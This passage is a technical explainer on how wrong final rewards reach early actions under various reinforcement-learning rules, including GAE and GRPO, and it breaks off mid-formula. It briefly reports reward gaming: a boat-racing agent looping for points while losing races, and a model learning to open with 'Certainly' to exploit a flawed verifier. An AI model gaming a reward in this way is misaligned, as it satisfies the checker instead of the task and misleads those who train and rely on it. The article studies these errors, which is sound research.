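# How errors in an end-of-episode reward affect the actions that came before it

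## An episode with one reward at the end

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a system learns a task by acting and receiving a reward, a number that grades the result. The system isn't shown the correct actions, but it becomes more likely to repeat actions that came before high rewards. In many tasks it receives only one reward, after the last action, because no one can check the outcome sooner. That reward is its only evidence about everything it did along the way, and an error in the reward makes that evidence wrong even for choices the system made at the start in response to an early signal.

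This arrangement is standard in training language models. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a grader scores the finished text. The grader may be a verifier (a program or model that marks the answer correct or incorrect) or a reward model (a model trained on human or AI preferences between responses). *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives lengths of about 500 tokens for answers to easy mathematics problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for answers to hard competition problems, with one reward per answer. The reward comes even later for agents, which are language models that browse the web, call tools or repair software over many turns. Their runs last from 10 to more than 100 turns, and in one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

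There is much less evidence on wrong rewards for agents than for single answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and found audits of the graders that score agents, but no study of how those graders' errors affect training. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) comes close to filling this gap. A vision-based judge decides whether an agent has completed its task, and the method treats that verdict as a noisy pass-or-fail signal.

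Animals learn under the same conditions. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes with food visible outside. One box opened only after three separate actions. With practice the cats escaped faster, and in one case the time fell from 300 seconds to six or seven. In a modern experiment, a mouse may hear a tone, choose a spout and wait for water, and the experimenter disturbs its dopamine signal at the moment of reward.

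### A cue, a choice and a mark

In a small invented task, a learner sees a cue and takes either a careful path or a shortcut. It then completes four more steps, which are much the same on both paths, and a checker gives 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The work deserves a pass 80% of the time on the careful path and 40% of the time on the shortcut. At first, the learner picks each path half the time.

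One run from cue to mark is an episode, a sequence of states, actions and rewards, $s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, a_1, r_1, \ldots$, that stops at a final state. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$; here $\pi(\text{careful} \mid \text{cue}) = 0.5$. Taking the path in response to the cue is a cue-driven action, since the learner commits to it before knowing anything about the outcome.

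The return is the sum of the rewards still to come. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of waiting. In an episode of $T$ steps,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1-t} r_{T-1}.$$

With a single reward $R$ at the last step, all other reward terms are zero, so $G_t = \gamma^{T-1-t}R$. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a final reward of 1 is discounted to 0.86 over 15 steps and to 0.84 over 17. When the length of the task is fixed in advance, designers can set $\gamma = 1$. In the invented task, this makes the returns of the first choice and the last step both equal to the mark.

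The value of a state is the return to expect from it under the current policy, $V(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$. At the cue that comes to $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$. If $Q(s,a)$ stands for the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, the advantage of the action is

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

which is $+0.2$ for the careful path and $-0.2$ for the shortcut. Advantages are what a learner needs in order to improve its first choice.

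It cannot observe them, though. It has only one mark per episode, and a mark of 1 might follow a good choice or a lucky bad one. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$ from each return and learn from the difference, $G_t - b(s_t)$. The baseline can be a running average of recent returns. *Mean Actor Critic* (2017) states that a baseline does not bias the direction of learning if it is the same for every action in a state, and that it reduces the scatter between episodes. A more ambitious baseline is a critic, a learned estimate $\hat V(s)$ of the value. *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) describes the usual way to learn this estimate, which is to minimize the average of $(G_t - \hat V(s_t))^2$ over past episodes.

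A critic also supplies a signal before the episode ends. The prediction error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

is the reward received plus the newly predicted value, minus the value predicted before. Suppose the critic is accurate. When the learner takes the careful path, the prediction rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and $\delta$ is $+0.2$, with four steps still to go and no reward in sight. During the routine steps the prediction stays near 0.8 and $\delta$ stays near zero. At the end a pass gives $1 - 0.8 = +0.2$, and a fail gives $-0.8$.

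### Late marks and wrong marks

Delay makes it unclear which action earned the reward, while distortion makes the reward itself wrong. The two problems often occur together, and either can cause a learner's poor early choices, but they need different remedies.

A delayed reward makes it hard to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it. Marvin Minsky described this problem, called credit assignment, in 1961. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning an action's influence over an outcome from a finite amount of experience. In their introductory example, an agent chooses between two actions in each of a few states, but the first action alone determines whether it reaches the rewarded square. Every later action receives the same return despite contributing nothing.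 Zhang notes the opposite problem in agents, where a wrong tool call at turn 3 causes dozens of correct later actions to be penalized.

Running more episodes helps when the reward is delayed. After a thousand runs of the invented task, the careful runs will average close to 0.8 and the shortcut runs close to 0.4, however late each mark came. If the reward is distorted, though, the error may remain however many runs are averaged. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) separates the true reward from the observed one and relates them through a corruption function, which gives the reward the learner will observe in each situation in place of the true one. In one of its examples, a boat-racing game, a trained agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets, collecting a high score and losing every race. More laps would not have corrected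 this, because the score on those laps really was high.

They also prove that a learner can do little about this unaided. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret (its shortfall in true reward against the best policy) is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with one where the true rewards are reversed and the corruption reverses them back, so the learner observes the same rewards in both. Marks that average 0.8 for careful work and 0.4 for the shortcut could come from an accurate checker, or from one that inverts every mark in a world where the shortcut is better. To tell which, the learner needs information from outside the marks, such as a few episodes graded by a trusted person. The assumption that *any* corruption is possible is extreme, and real checkers are seldom so badly wrong, but the result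 explains why work on wrong rewards always begins by assuming something about the errors.

*Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes a stochastic reward, which varies from one occasion to the next, from a corrupted one, which fails to match the true reward. One careful run in five fails through bad luck, and a 0 for that run is correct even though the choice was sound. The correct reward also depends on the designer's aim. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the aim is valid reasoning, a correct final answer that rests on flawed steps is a wrong outcome, and a checker that looks only at the answer will pass it in error.

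### Kinds of distortion

$R$ is the reward the outcome deserved, and $\tilde R$ is the reward the learner received. The errors that can make the two unequal affect the first choice in very different ways, as the invented task shows.

| Distortion | Average mark, careful | Average mark, shortcut | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| Zero-mean noise: 0.3 added or subtracted by coin toss | 0.80 | 0.40 | +0.40 |
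| Constant offset: 0.5 added to every mark | 1.30 | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| Weakened reward: every mark halved | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| Random false passes (10%) and false fails (20%) | 0.66 | 0.38 | +0.28 |
| Path-dependent error: 75% of failed shortcuts pass | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Zero-mean noise makes individual rewards less reliable but does not change the average rewards. A constant offset shifts both averages by the same amount, and a weakened reward reduces the difference between them.

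Noise on a pass-or-fail mark cannot be of the coin-toss kind, because the mark has nowhere to go but from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The errors are therefore false passes and false fails. Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that a failed episode passes and $\rho^-$ the probability that a successful one fails. If those probabilities depend on nothing except the true outcome, Gupta and Joshi give the average delivered mark as

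$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R \mid R] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,R.$$

On average, random false marks thus add a constant to the reward and shrink the difference between success and failure. With the rates in the table, the formula becomes $0.1 + 0.7R$, so the constant is 0.1 and the difference is seven tenths of its original size. For rewards with more than two levels, *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) replaces the pair of rates with a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each delivered reward for each true one.

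Measured error rates vary considerably with the checker. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker with 10.4% false fails and no false passes, and a language-model verifier with 16.2% false fails and 33.6% false passes. If those errors were random, the factor in front of $R$ would be about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes the same pattern, with rigid rules rejecting valid answers and model judges crediting wrong ones. But the errors don't seem random. Rules tend to fail on particular formats, and Gupta and Joshi report that some judges will approve a response consisting of a single colon.

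These errors belong in the table's last row. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, given the correct mark, it is independent of the question and the response, and systematic if it depends on them. In one set-up, they altered an otherwise accurate verifier to pass any answer containing the word "Certainly". The trained model came to begin its answers with that word, so the first action of the episode caused the error in the final reward.

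You can't reliably tell from the share of wrong marks whether the errors are random or systematic. In the last row of the table, when the learner splits its choices evenly, 22.5% of all marks are wrong and the shortcut looks better than the careful path. Random errors that flip the same share of marks would leave the careful path ahead by 0.22. Systematic error rates also change with the policy. At first, the path-dependent checker passes 56% of the episodes that should fail. Once the learner takes the shortcut nine times in ten, the same checker passes 72% of them. Egashira and colleagues observe that under random noise this rate stays constant throughout training.

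### What a wrong mark can still change

The learner receives the reward only after it has finished acting, so a false pass cannot change the earlier actions in that episode. The final reward can only affect early actions in later episodes, which it can do in two ways.

*Reinforcement Learning* separates the things that change while an agent operates. The agent has an internal state, which it updates as observations come in and typically resets when a new episode begins. It also has policy parameters, the numbers that fix how it responds to a given state, and a learning algorithm may adjust these on a slower time scale. Performing means acting with the parameters as they stand; learning means changing them. Let $\theta$ be the parameters and $m$ whatever memory the learner brings from earlier episodes. The probability of the careful path is then

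$$\pi(\text{careful} \mid \text{cue}, m; \theta),$$

and both $m$ and $\theta$ were settled before the cue appeared. A wrong mark can reach the next episode's choice by changing $\theta$, which requires a learning rule to be running, or by leaving a trace in $m$. If neither changes, the probability at the next cue is exactly what it was.

Wrong marks don't affect the later behaviour of a language model with frozen weights that starts each conversation afresh. Even if a grader marks a million of its answers wrongly, the distribution of its next opening sentence stays the same. But if the same model can read a file of its past attempts and their scores, it may see a false fail after careful work and switch to the shortcut at the next cue, with no change to its weights. Everitt and colleagues define an agent broadly, as a policy that selects each action from the whole history of states, actions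 and observed rewards. Such an agent can behave differently as its history grows, even though the function from history to action stays fixed. A policy is therefore unaffected by wrong marks only if training has stopped and it has no access to the reward history.

A learner told in its prompt that the checker passes everything may take the shortcut before it receives any reward. The prompt causes that choice, though it can look like an effect of the reward error. The learner would make the same choice even if the checker then graded the episode correctly.

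## How the final reward reaches an earlier action

The learning rule determines how much an error in the final reward changes a learner's parameters and when the error affects the first action. For the same error, common learning rules differ greatly in both.

The careful path of the invented task is a chain of five states, from the cue $s_0$ to $s_4$. The learner acts once in each state and receives the mark after the fifth action. There is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), and the learning rate $\alpha$, the fraction of a discrepancy that one update corrects, is 0.1. Suppose two learners start with the same value estimates and always take this path, through identical episodes. One receives the deserved reward $R$ and the other receives $R + e$, where $e$ is $+1$ for a false pass and $-1$ for a false fail. Any difference between their estimates afterwards comes from the error.

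### Updating the value of the cue

Monte Carlo learning waits for the episode to finish and moves each state's estimate toward the return that followed it:

$$\hat V(s_t) \leftarrow \hat V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,G_t - \hat V(s_t)\,].$$

Without discounting, the return from every state in the chain equals the mark, so adding $e$ to the mark moves all five estimates, including the cue's, by $0.1e$ in the first episode. With discounting, an estimate $k$ steps before the last action would move by $\alpha\gamma^k e$. The drawback of using the return directly is that it also includes the effects of every chance event in the episode. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, a method for tasks with delayed rewards, point out that a Monte Carlo estimate has to average over every future that could follow an action.

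One-step temporal-difference learning doesn't wait for the end. After each action it corrects the estimate by a fraction of the prediction error $\delta_t$, which already contains the next state's estimate:

$$\hat V(s_t) \leftarrow \hat V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t.$$

Only the update at $s_4$ uses the final reward, so after the first episode the two learners' estimates differ only at $s_4$, by $0.1e$. In the second episode the update at $s_3$ uses the estimate of $s_4$, so the estimates of $s_3$ then differ by $0.1 \times 0.1e = 0.01e$. The error reaches one state further back in each episode, and its first effect on each state is a tenth of its first effect on the state after it. It first changes the cue's value in the fifth episode, by $0.1^5 e = 0.00001e$.

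The error takes five episodes to reach the cue because the learner updates the states in the order it visits them. If it stored the episode and updated from the last state to the first, the error would reach the cue in one episode. The cue's value would still change by only $0.00001e$, since each of the five updates multiplies the error by 0.1.

Eligibility traces combine the two approaches. The learner keeps a number $z(s)$ for each state, which rises when it visits the state and fades afterwards, and it uses each new prediction error to update all recently visited states at once:

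$$z_t(s) = \gamma\lambda\, z_{t-1}(s) + \mathbf{1}[s = s_t], \qquad \hat V(s) \leftarrow \hat V(s) + \alpha\, \delta_t\, z_t(s).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[s = s_t]$ is 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the trace fades. Arjona-Medina and colleagues derive an update of this form for a neural network that predicts future reward. In their version, the trace accumulates gradients instead of visits.

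When the mark arrives, the cue's trace has decayed over four steps to $(\gamma\lambda)^4$. With $\lambda = 0.95$ that is 0.81, so the error changes the cue's value by $0.081e$ in the first episode. With $\lambda = 0$, the rule is one-step learning. With $\lambda = 1$, it gives the Monte Carlo result of $0.1e$, because on this chain the prediction errors from the cue to the end add up to the return minus the cue's old value.

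### One wrong mark and a lasting error

These figures are for the error's first arrival at the cue. What happens next depends on whether the error recurs.

Suppose the second learner receives $R + e$ in one episode and correct marks from then on. Each Monte Carlo update keeps 90% of the old estimate and takes the other 10% from the new return, so the initial difference of $0.1e$ shrinks by a tenth per episode and is less than half its original size after seven more episodes. Under one-step learning, the error keeps moving back along the chain long after the wrong mark, so the difference at the cue grows slowly to about $0.021e$ around the 40th episode and then fades.

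If every mark contains the error, the same updates move the estimate toward the wrong target, each closing a tenth of the remaining gap. After $n$ episodes, the Monte Carlo difference at the cue is $(1 - 0.9^n)\,e$. The difference passes $0.5e$ in the seventh episode with Monte Carlo, the ninth with traces at $\lambda = 0.95$, and the 47th with one-step learning, but it approaches $e$ with all three methods.

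The one-step figure comes from a simple recursion. If $d_i(n)$ is the difference, after $n$ episodes, at the $i$-th state counting back from the end, then

$$d_i(n) = 0.9\,d_i(n-1) + 0.1\,d_{i-1}(n-1), \qquad d_0 = e.$$

If the difference starts at zero, its solution is $e$ times the probability of at least $i$ successes in $n$ independent trials, each with a 10% chance of success. The cue is fifth from the end, so $i = 5$, and five successes take 50 trials on average. In general, the difference reaches half of $e$ after roughly $i/\alpha$ episodes.

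*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina et al.) states that under one-step learning, the number of updates needed to correct a biased estimate grows exponentially with the delay. On an unbranched chain, the first effect of an error to reach the cue does shrink exponentially with the delay. But the time the effect takes to reach half its full size grows only in proportion to the delay, because every episode passes through the same states and adds to the same estimates. A lasting error therefore still reaches the cue under one-step learning, though slowly.

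Pignatelli and colleagues' account of how values converge explains why a one-off error in the final reward fades while a lasting one does not. The Bellman operator replaces each state's value with the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Applying it to two different sets of estimates brings them closer together by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so repeated application leads to the same fixed point from any starting estimates. (With $\gamma = 1$ this is no longer guaranteed, but a chain that always ends after five steps still reaches its fixed point in five applications.) A one-off error changes only the estimates, and repeated application removes its effect. A lasting error changes the reward inside the operator, which moves the fixed point, so more training brings the estimates closer to the values of a task with the wrong reward.

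### From the cue's value to the choice of path

The value of the cue is only a prediction, and by itself it doesn't favour either path. Policy-gradient methods change the choice directly. They adjust the policy's parameters after each batch of episodes by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t \hat A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the policy's learning rate and $\hat A_t$ is an estimate of the advantage. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a_t$ more likely. A positive $\hat A_t$ moves the parameters that way, and a negative one moves them back.

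The simplest estimate, the return minus a baseline, contains the whole error at every step. Suppose the policy has a single parameter $\theta$, the log-odds of taking the careful path, and starts at even odds. The gradient is then $+0.5$ after a careful choice and $-0.5$ after a shortcut. A false fail on a careful run lowers the log-odds by $0.5\eta$ relative to a correct pass. With correct marks, the log-odds rise by $0.1\eta$ per episode on average at this point, so one false fail cancels about five episodes of progress. Unlike a value update, which overwrites part of the old estimate, a policy update does not overwrite earlier changes, so the shift remains until later episodes push the odds back.

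Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced the estimate that many later methods use in place of the plain return. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the prediction errors from the action onward and gives less weight to later ones:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-1-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

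The effect of a wrong mark follows in a few lines. No state follows the last step, so the last prediction error is $\delta_{T-1} = R - \hat V(s_{T-1})$. All earlier prediction errors depend on the critic alone, because their rewards are zero. Now replace $R$ with $R + e$ and hold the critic fixed. The last prediction error rises by $e$ and the others stay the same. For an action $k$ steps before the last one, $t = T-1-k$, the last prediction error enters the sum at $l = k$. The advantage therefore changes by

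$$\Delta \hat A_{T-1-k} = (\gamma\lambda)^k\, e.$$

Schulman and colleagues' definition of GAE gives the same factor. GAE is a weighted average of estimates that use the actual rewards for one step, two steps, three steps and so on, then the critic's prediction for the rest. Only estimates that run to the end of the episode include the final reward. Their total weight is $\lambda^k$, and discounting multiplies the final reward by $\gamma^k$, so the combined factor is $(\gamma\lambda)^k$.

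With $\gamma = 1$, the share of the error that reaches an action directly is as follows.

| $\lambda$ | 4 steps before the last | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 81% | 36% | 0.6% | effectively 0 |
| 0.99 | 96% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the invented task, only four steps separate the first action from the last, so most of the error reaches the first action even with $\lambda = 0.95$. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, describe $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ as common settings in RLHF, and trace the value of $\lambda$ to simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate during the episode. When a language model's answer runs to several thousand tokens and the only reward comes at the end, the first tokens receive practically nothing from it by this route.

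The factor scales the correct part of the mark as much as the error. A low $\lambda$ therefore reduces the effect of wrong marks on early actions only by reducing the effect of all marks, which leaves the credit for those actions to the critic. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes the dependence on the critic, and Schulman and colleagues show that an inaccurate critic then does not bias the estimate. However, their result is about the advantage under the reward the learner receives. If the marks are wrong on average, the estimate is unbiased for that advantage, not for the one that correct marks would give.

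### The slower route through the critic

The derivation held the critic fixed, but in practice the critic learns from the same marks. Its errors then reach the first action by another route. The first term of the GAE sum at the cue is

$$\delta_0 = \hat V(s_1) - \hat V(s_0),$$

and its weight is 1 whatever $\lambda$ is. Once the critic has absorbed a wrong reward into its estimate for the state after the first choice, that mistake enters the first action's advantage undiminished, even if the mark itself is thousands of steps away.

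The path-dependent checker from the earlier table gives average marks of 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.80 for the careful path, so a critic learns a value of 0.825 for the cue. The first prediction error is then $+0.025$ for the shortcut and $-0.025$ for the careful path. With accurate marks, these values would be $-0.2$ and $+0.2$. The checker's mistakes therefore reverse the sign of the first prediction error in every episode, including those it later marks correctly.

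A constant offset, by contrast, eventually cancels out, because the critic learns to raise its estimates for the cue and for both next states by the same amount. A single wrong mark also does little lasting damage to the critic, since later marks overwrite it.

The speed of this route depends on how the critic is trained. Yuan and colleagues show that when the critic's training targets use $\lambda < 1$, the final reward fades before it reaches early tokens, just as it does in the advantage. They propose $\lambda = 1.0$ for the critic and $0.95$ for the policy. *VAPO* (2025), a later training method for long reasoning tasks, also uses separate values for the two. With the critic's $\lambda$ at 1, the first update after the episode includes the full final reward in the first token's training target. The reward therefore reaches early tokens that it would otherwise barely affect, whether it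 is correct or wrong.

The experiments supporting this change used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The model solved 5.6% of the problems when trained with the baseline, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change an action's probability. It solved 41.9% with the full method and 29.4% with a version that lacked the separate $\lambda$ values. That drop may come from a change in the policy's $\lambda$ instead of decay in the critic's targets, because on three of the four reported scores, the version exactly matches a run in which the policy's $\lambda$ was 1. Schulman and colleagues had compared both kinds of critic target on simulated robots and noticed no difference in performance, but those robots received a reward at every step.

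Most of the baseline's failure had another cause, which shows that a critic can distort early actions even when the final reward has no error. The critic commonly starts as a copy of a reward model, which is trained to score finished responses. Yuan and colleagues found that the reward model gives lower scores to less complete responses, so the critic's predictions rose as the response went on, and each rise counted as a positive prediction error. If the prediction rises by $c$ per token and $\lambda = 0.95$, these errors add nearly $20c$ to the advantage of a token far from the end, and less to tokens near the end. The verifier checked only the final answer, so length did not affect the reward, but the early tokens still received inflated advantages and the model's responses became much shorter. Training the critic on responses from a fixed policy before the main run prevented the collapse.

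The order of updates also matters. Schulman and colleagues compute advantages with the old critic and update it only afterwards. If the critic were updated first and fitted the latest episode perfectly, every prediction error would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that episode. When the final reward is wrong, the usual order means that the error reaches the policy before the critic has absorbed any of it.

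### Comparing answers within a group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does not use a critic. This is partly for a practical reason, since a critic is usually another model about as large as the policy. The paper also notes that a critic is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score.

In place of a critic, the method samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. With $N$ responses and rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_N$, the advantage of response $i$ is

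$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

Leaving out the safeguards that limit each step, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the update as

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_i$ is the whole response. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so $\hat A_i$ multiplies the gradient of each token equally. An error in the mark reaches the first token in the same update as the last, at the same size. Distance from the end makes no difference.

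The size of the error depends on the other responses in the group. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are wrong. If the checker marks them correctly, the rewards are identical and every advantage is zero, so the group provides no learning signal, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes. If the checker passes one response by mistake, the mean becomes 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33. The advantage of that response rises to 2.65, and the other seven fall to $-0.38$. Every token of the wrongly passed response, from the first onward, becomes more likely. In a group with four correct passes and four correct fails, wrongly passing one of the failed responses moves its advantage from $-1$ to $+0.77$, a smaller change.

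In general, when only one of N responses passes, its advantage is $\sqrt{N-1}$. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, so a false pass would have an advantage of 7.9 if the other 63 responses failed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as a bias of the method, because the standard deviation is small and the advantages are large when nearly all answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong. A checker's rare errors therefore have the most effect on prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. One wrong mark also changes the advantages of the correctly marked responses in its group, which does not happen when a critic supplies the baseline.

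Normalization removes errors that affect the whole group equally. Subtracting the mean removes a constant offset, and dividing by the standard deviation undoes any fixed factor by which the checker has shrunk the rewards. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) describes a variant by Liu and colleagues that omits the division by the standard deviation. In the example of eight wrong responses, this would give the false pass an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65.

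Response length can also scale the effect on the first token. The original objective averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\!\big(w_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The ratio $w_{i,t}$ compares the token's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that generated the response. Clipping stops the objective from rewarding changes in that ratio beyond a set range, and the last term penalizes drift from a reference model. Both safeguards apply in the same way whether the reward is right or wrong. *DeepSeekMath* also made only one policy update per batch, so the ratio was still 1 and clipping had no effect. The factor $1/|y_i|$ matters more here because it gives the first token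 of a 10,000-token response one twentieth of the weight of the first token of a 500-token response with the same advantage.

*Thinkless* (2025) shows the consequences for a cue-driven action. Its model responds to a question by first producing a control token that commits it to either a long or a short answer. Under standard GRPO, the token for long answers received slower updates because those responses contained more tokens. Within 120 updates, the number of long responses had fallen below 10. The paper attributes this collapse to the imbalance and corrects it by balancing the control token's updates against those of the rest of the response. The same imbalance would apply to reward errors, so a false pass on a short answer would change the choice of control token more than a false pass on a long one.

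According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most reinforcement-learning libraries now remove this dependence by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token the same weight. An error in the reward then affects the first token of a long answer as much as the first token of a short one.

The table compares the rules. The first three rows show the change in the cue's value in the five-state chain. The other rows show the change in the first action's advantage, which the policy update multiplies by its own learning rate.

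| Rule | When the error first arrives | Size on arrival | What filters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo values | First episode | $0.1e$ | Later correct returns overwrite a one-off error |
| One-step temporal-difference learning | Fifth episode | $0.00001e$ | A factor of $\alpha$ at each state; later correct marks overwrite a one-off error |
| Eligibility traces, $\lambda = 0.95$ | First episode | $0.081e$ | A factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per step; later correct marks overwrite a one-off error |
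| Policy gradient with GAE, directly from the mark ($\gamma = 1$, $\lambda = 0.95$) | First policy update | $0.81e$ after 4 steps, $0.006e$ after 100 | A factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per step |
| Policy gradient with GAE, through the critic | Once the critic has begun to learn the wrong reward | The error in $\hat V(s_1)$ minus the error in $\hat V(s_0)$ | Errors common to all paths cancel; one-off errors fade |
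| GRPO | First policy update | The same at every token; 2.65 for a lone false pass among eight | The group comparison removes shared offsets and scaling; the original version also divides by response length |

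## Random errors in the final reward

Random errors in the final reward favor the first action in some episodes and count against it in others, so they largely cancel over many episodes. They still slow learning, especially for early actions that only weakly influence the outcome.

### Noise that averages to zero

Suppose the learner receives $R + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $v$ and averages zero whatever happened in the episode. If the learner applies the full return at every step, its policy-gradient estimate from one episode is

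$$\tilde g = \sum_t \big(R + \varepsilon - b(s_t)\big)\,S_t = g + \varepsilon \sum_t S_t, \qquad S_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $g$ is the estimate that the correct reward would have given. The noise term averages zero, so the expected gradient stays the same.

The variance grows, however. The noise is uncorrelated with $g$, so its contribution simply adds to the existing variance. The contributions of different steps don't interact either, because the average of $S_t$ over the policy's own actions is zero in every state: $\sum_a \pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \sum_a \pi = \nabla 1 = 0$. This leaves

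$$\operatorname{Cov}(\tilde g) = \operatorname{Cov}(g) + v \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[S_t S_t^{\top}\big].$$

The same formula gives the variance added by early and late steps. For a choice between two actions with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, parameterized by the log-odds, the added variance is $v\,p(1-p)$. It is largest when $p = 1/2$ and approaches zero as the policy settles on one action.

In the invented task, the variance of the first choice's gradient is 0.05 with correct marks and a baseline of 0.6. Coin-toss noise of ±0.3 has a variance of 0.09, which adds 0.0225 to the gradient's variance and brings it to 0.0725. The expected gradient is still 0.1, so the learner needs 1.45 times as many episodes to estimate it equally well. A choice at the last step with the same odds and the same effect on the outcome would need the same increase.

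A better baseline can remove variation in the return that is predictable from the state, but it cannot remove the noise, which is unpredictable. GAE with $\lambda < 1$ reduces the variance that the noise adds directly to an early action's advantage estimate. For an action $k$ steps before the final reward, it multiplies that variance by $(\gamma\lambda)^{2k}$. The estimate then depends more on the critic, which random errors affect less than they affect any single return because the critic averages over many episodes.

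Random errors in the final reward obscure the effects of early actions more when later events weaken those effects. Suppose an early choice and a late one could each raise the chance of success by 0.4, but in half of all episodes a later decision or an accident undoes the early one. The early choice's average effect is then 0.2. The number of episodes needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so the early choice needs about four times as many. The reverse is true when the first action alone determines the outcome, as in Pignatelli and colleagues' example.

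### False passes and false fails

When the final reward is a pass-or-fail mark, random errors also shrink the difference that an early action makes to the average reward. Suppose an action raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, and the verifier fails 20% of successes and passes 20% of failures. If the true chance of success is $R$, the average mark is $0.2 + 0.6R$. The action therefore raises the average mark from 0.50 to 0.56, a gain of 0.06 instead of the 0.10 it would be without errors.

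To compare two actions, a learner needs a number of episodes proportional to the sum of the two variances divided by the square of the gap:

$$\frac{0.2500 + 0.2464}{0.06^2} \Big/ \frac{0.25 + 0.24}{0.10^2} \approx 2.8.$$

Almost all of this increase comes from the smaller gap, which alone contributes a factor of $1/0.6^2 \approx 2.78$. For the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% significance level, the learner would need about 385 episodes of each action with correct marks and about 1,080 with this verifier.

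Learning a late action that raised the chance of success from 25% to 75% would take about 12 episodes with correct marks and 40 with the noisy ones. The number grows by a factor of 3.4, slightly more than for the early action, but the late action is still far easier to learn. Noise thus multiplies the number of episodes needed to learn any action by a broadly similar factor, so it adds the most episodes when the action's effect was already hard to detect.

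### Youden's index and the speed of learning

The factor 0.6 in this example is Youden's index, the true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

A perfect checker has $J = 1$, a coin toss has $J = 0$, and a checker that passes wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative $J$. Rad and colleagues use this index to predict how training proceeds under GRPO. They treat each prompt as a bandit problem, in which the learner makes one choice and receives its reward. The options are a few recurring types of solution, some correct and some wrong. They call the probability $p$ of a wrong solution the bad mass.

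The derivation has three steps. In a large group, the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma(p)$, where $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the marks. The policy-gradient update changes the log-odds of a wrong solution in proportion to that gap times $p(1-p)$. Converting log-odds back to a probability brings in $p(1-p)$ again, so with one correct and one wrong type of solution,

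$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2, \qquad \sigma(p)^2 = q(1-q), \quad q = (1-\rho^-) - Jp,$$

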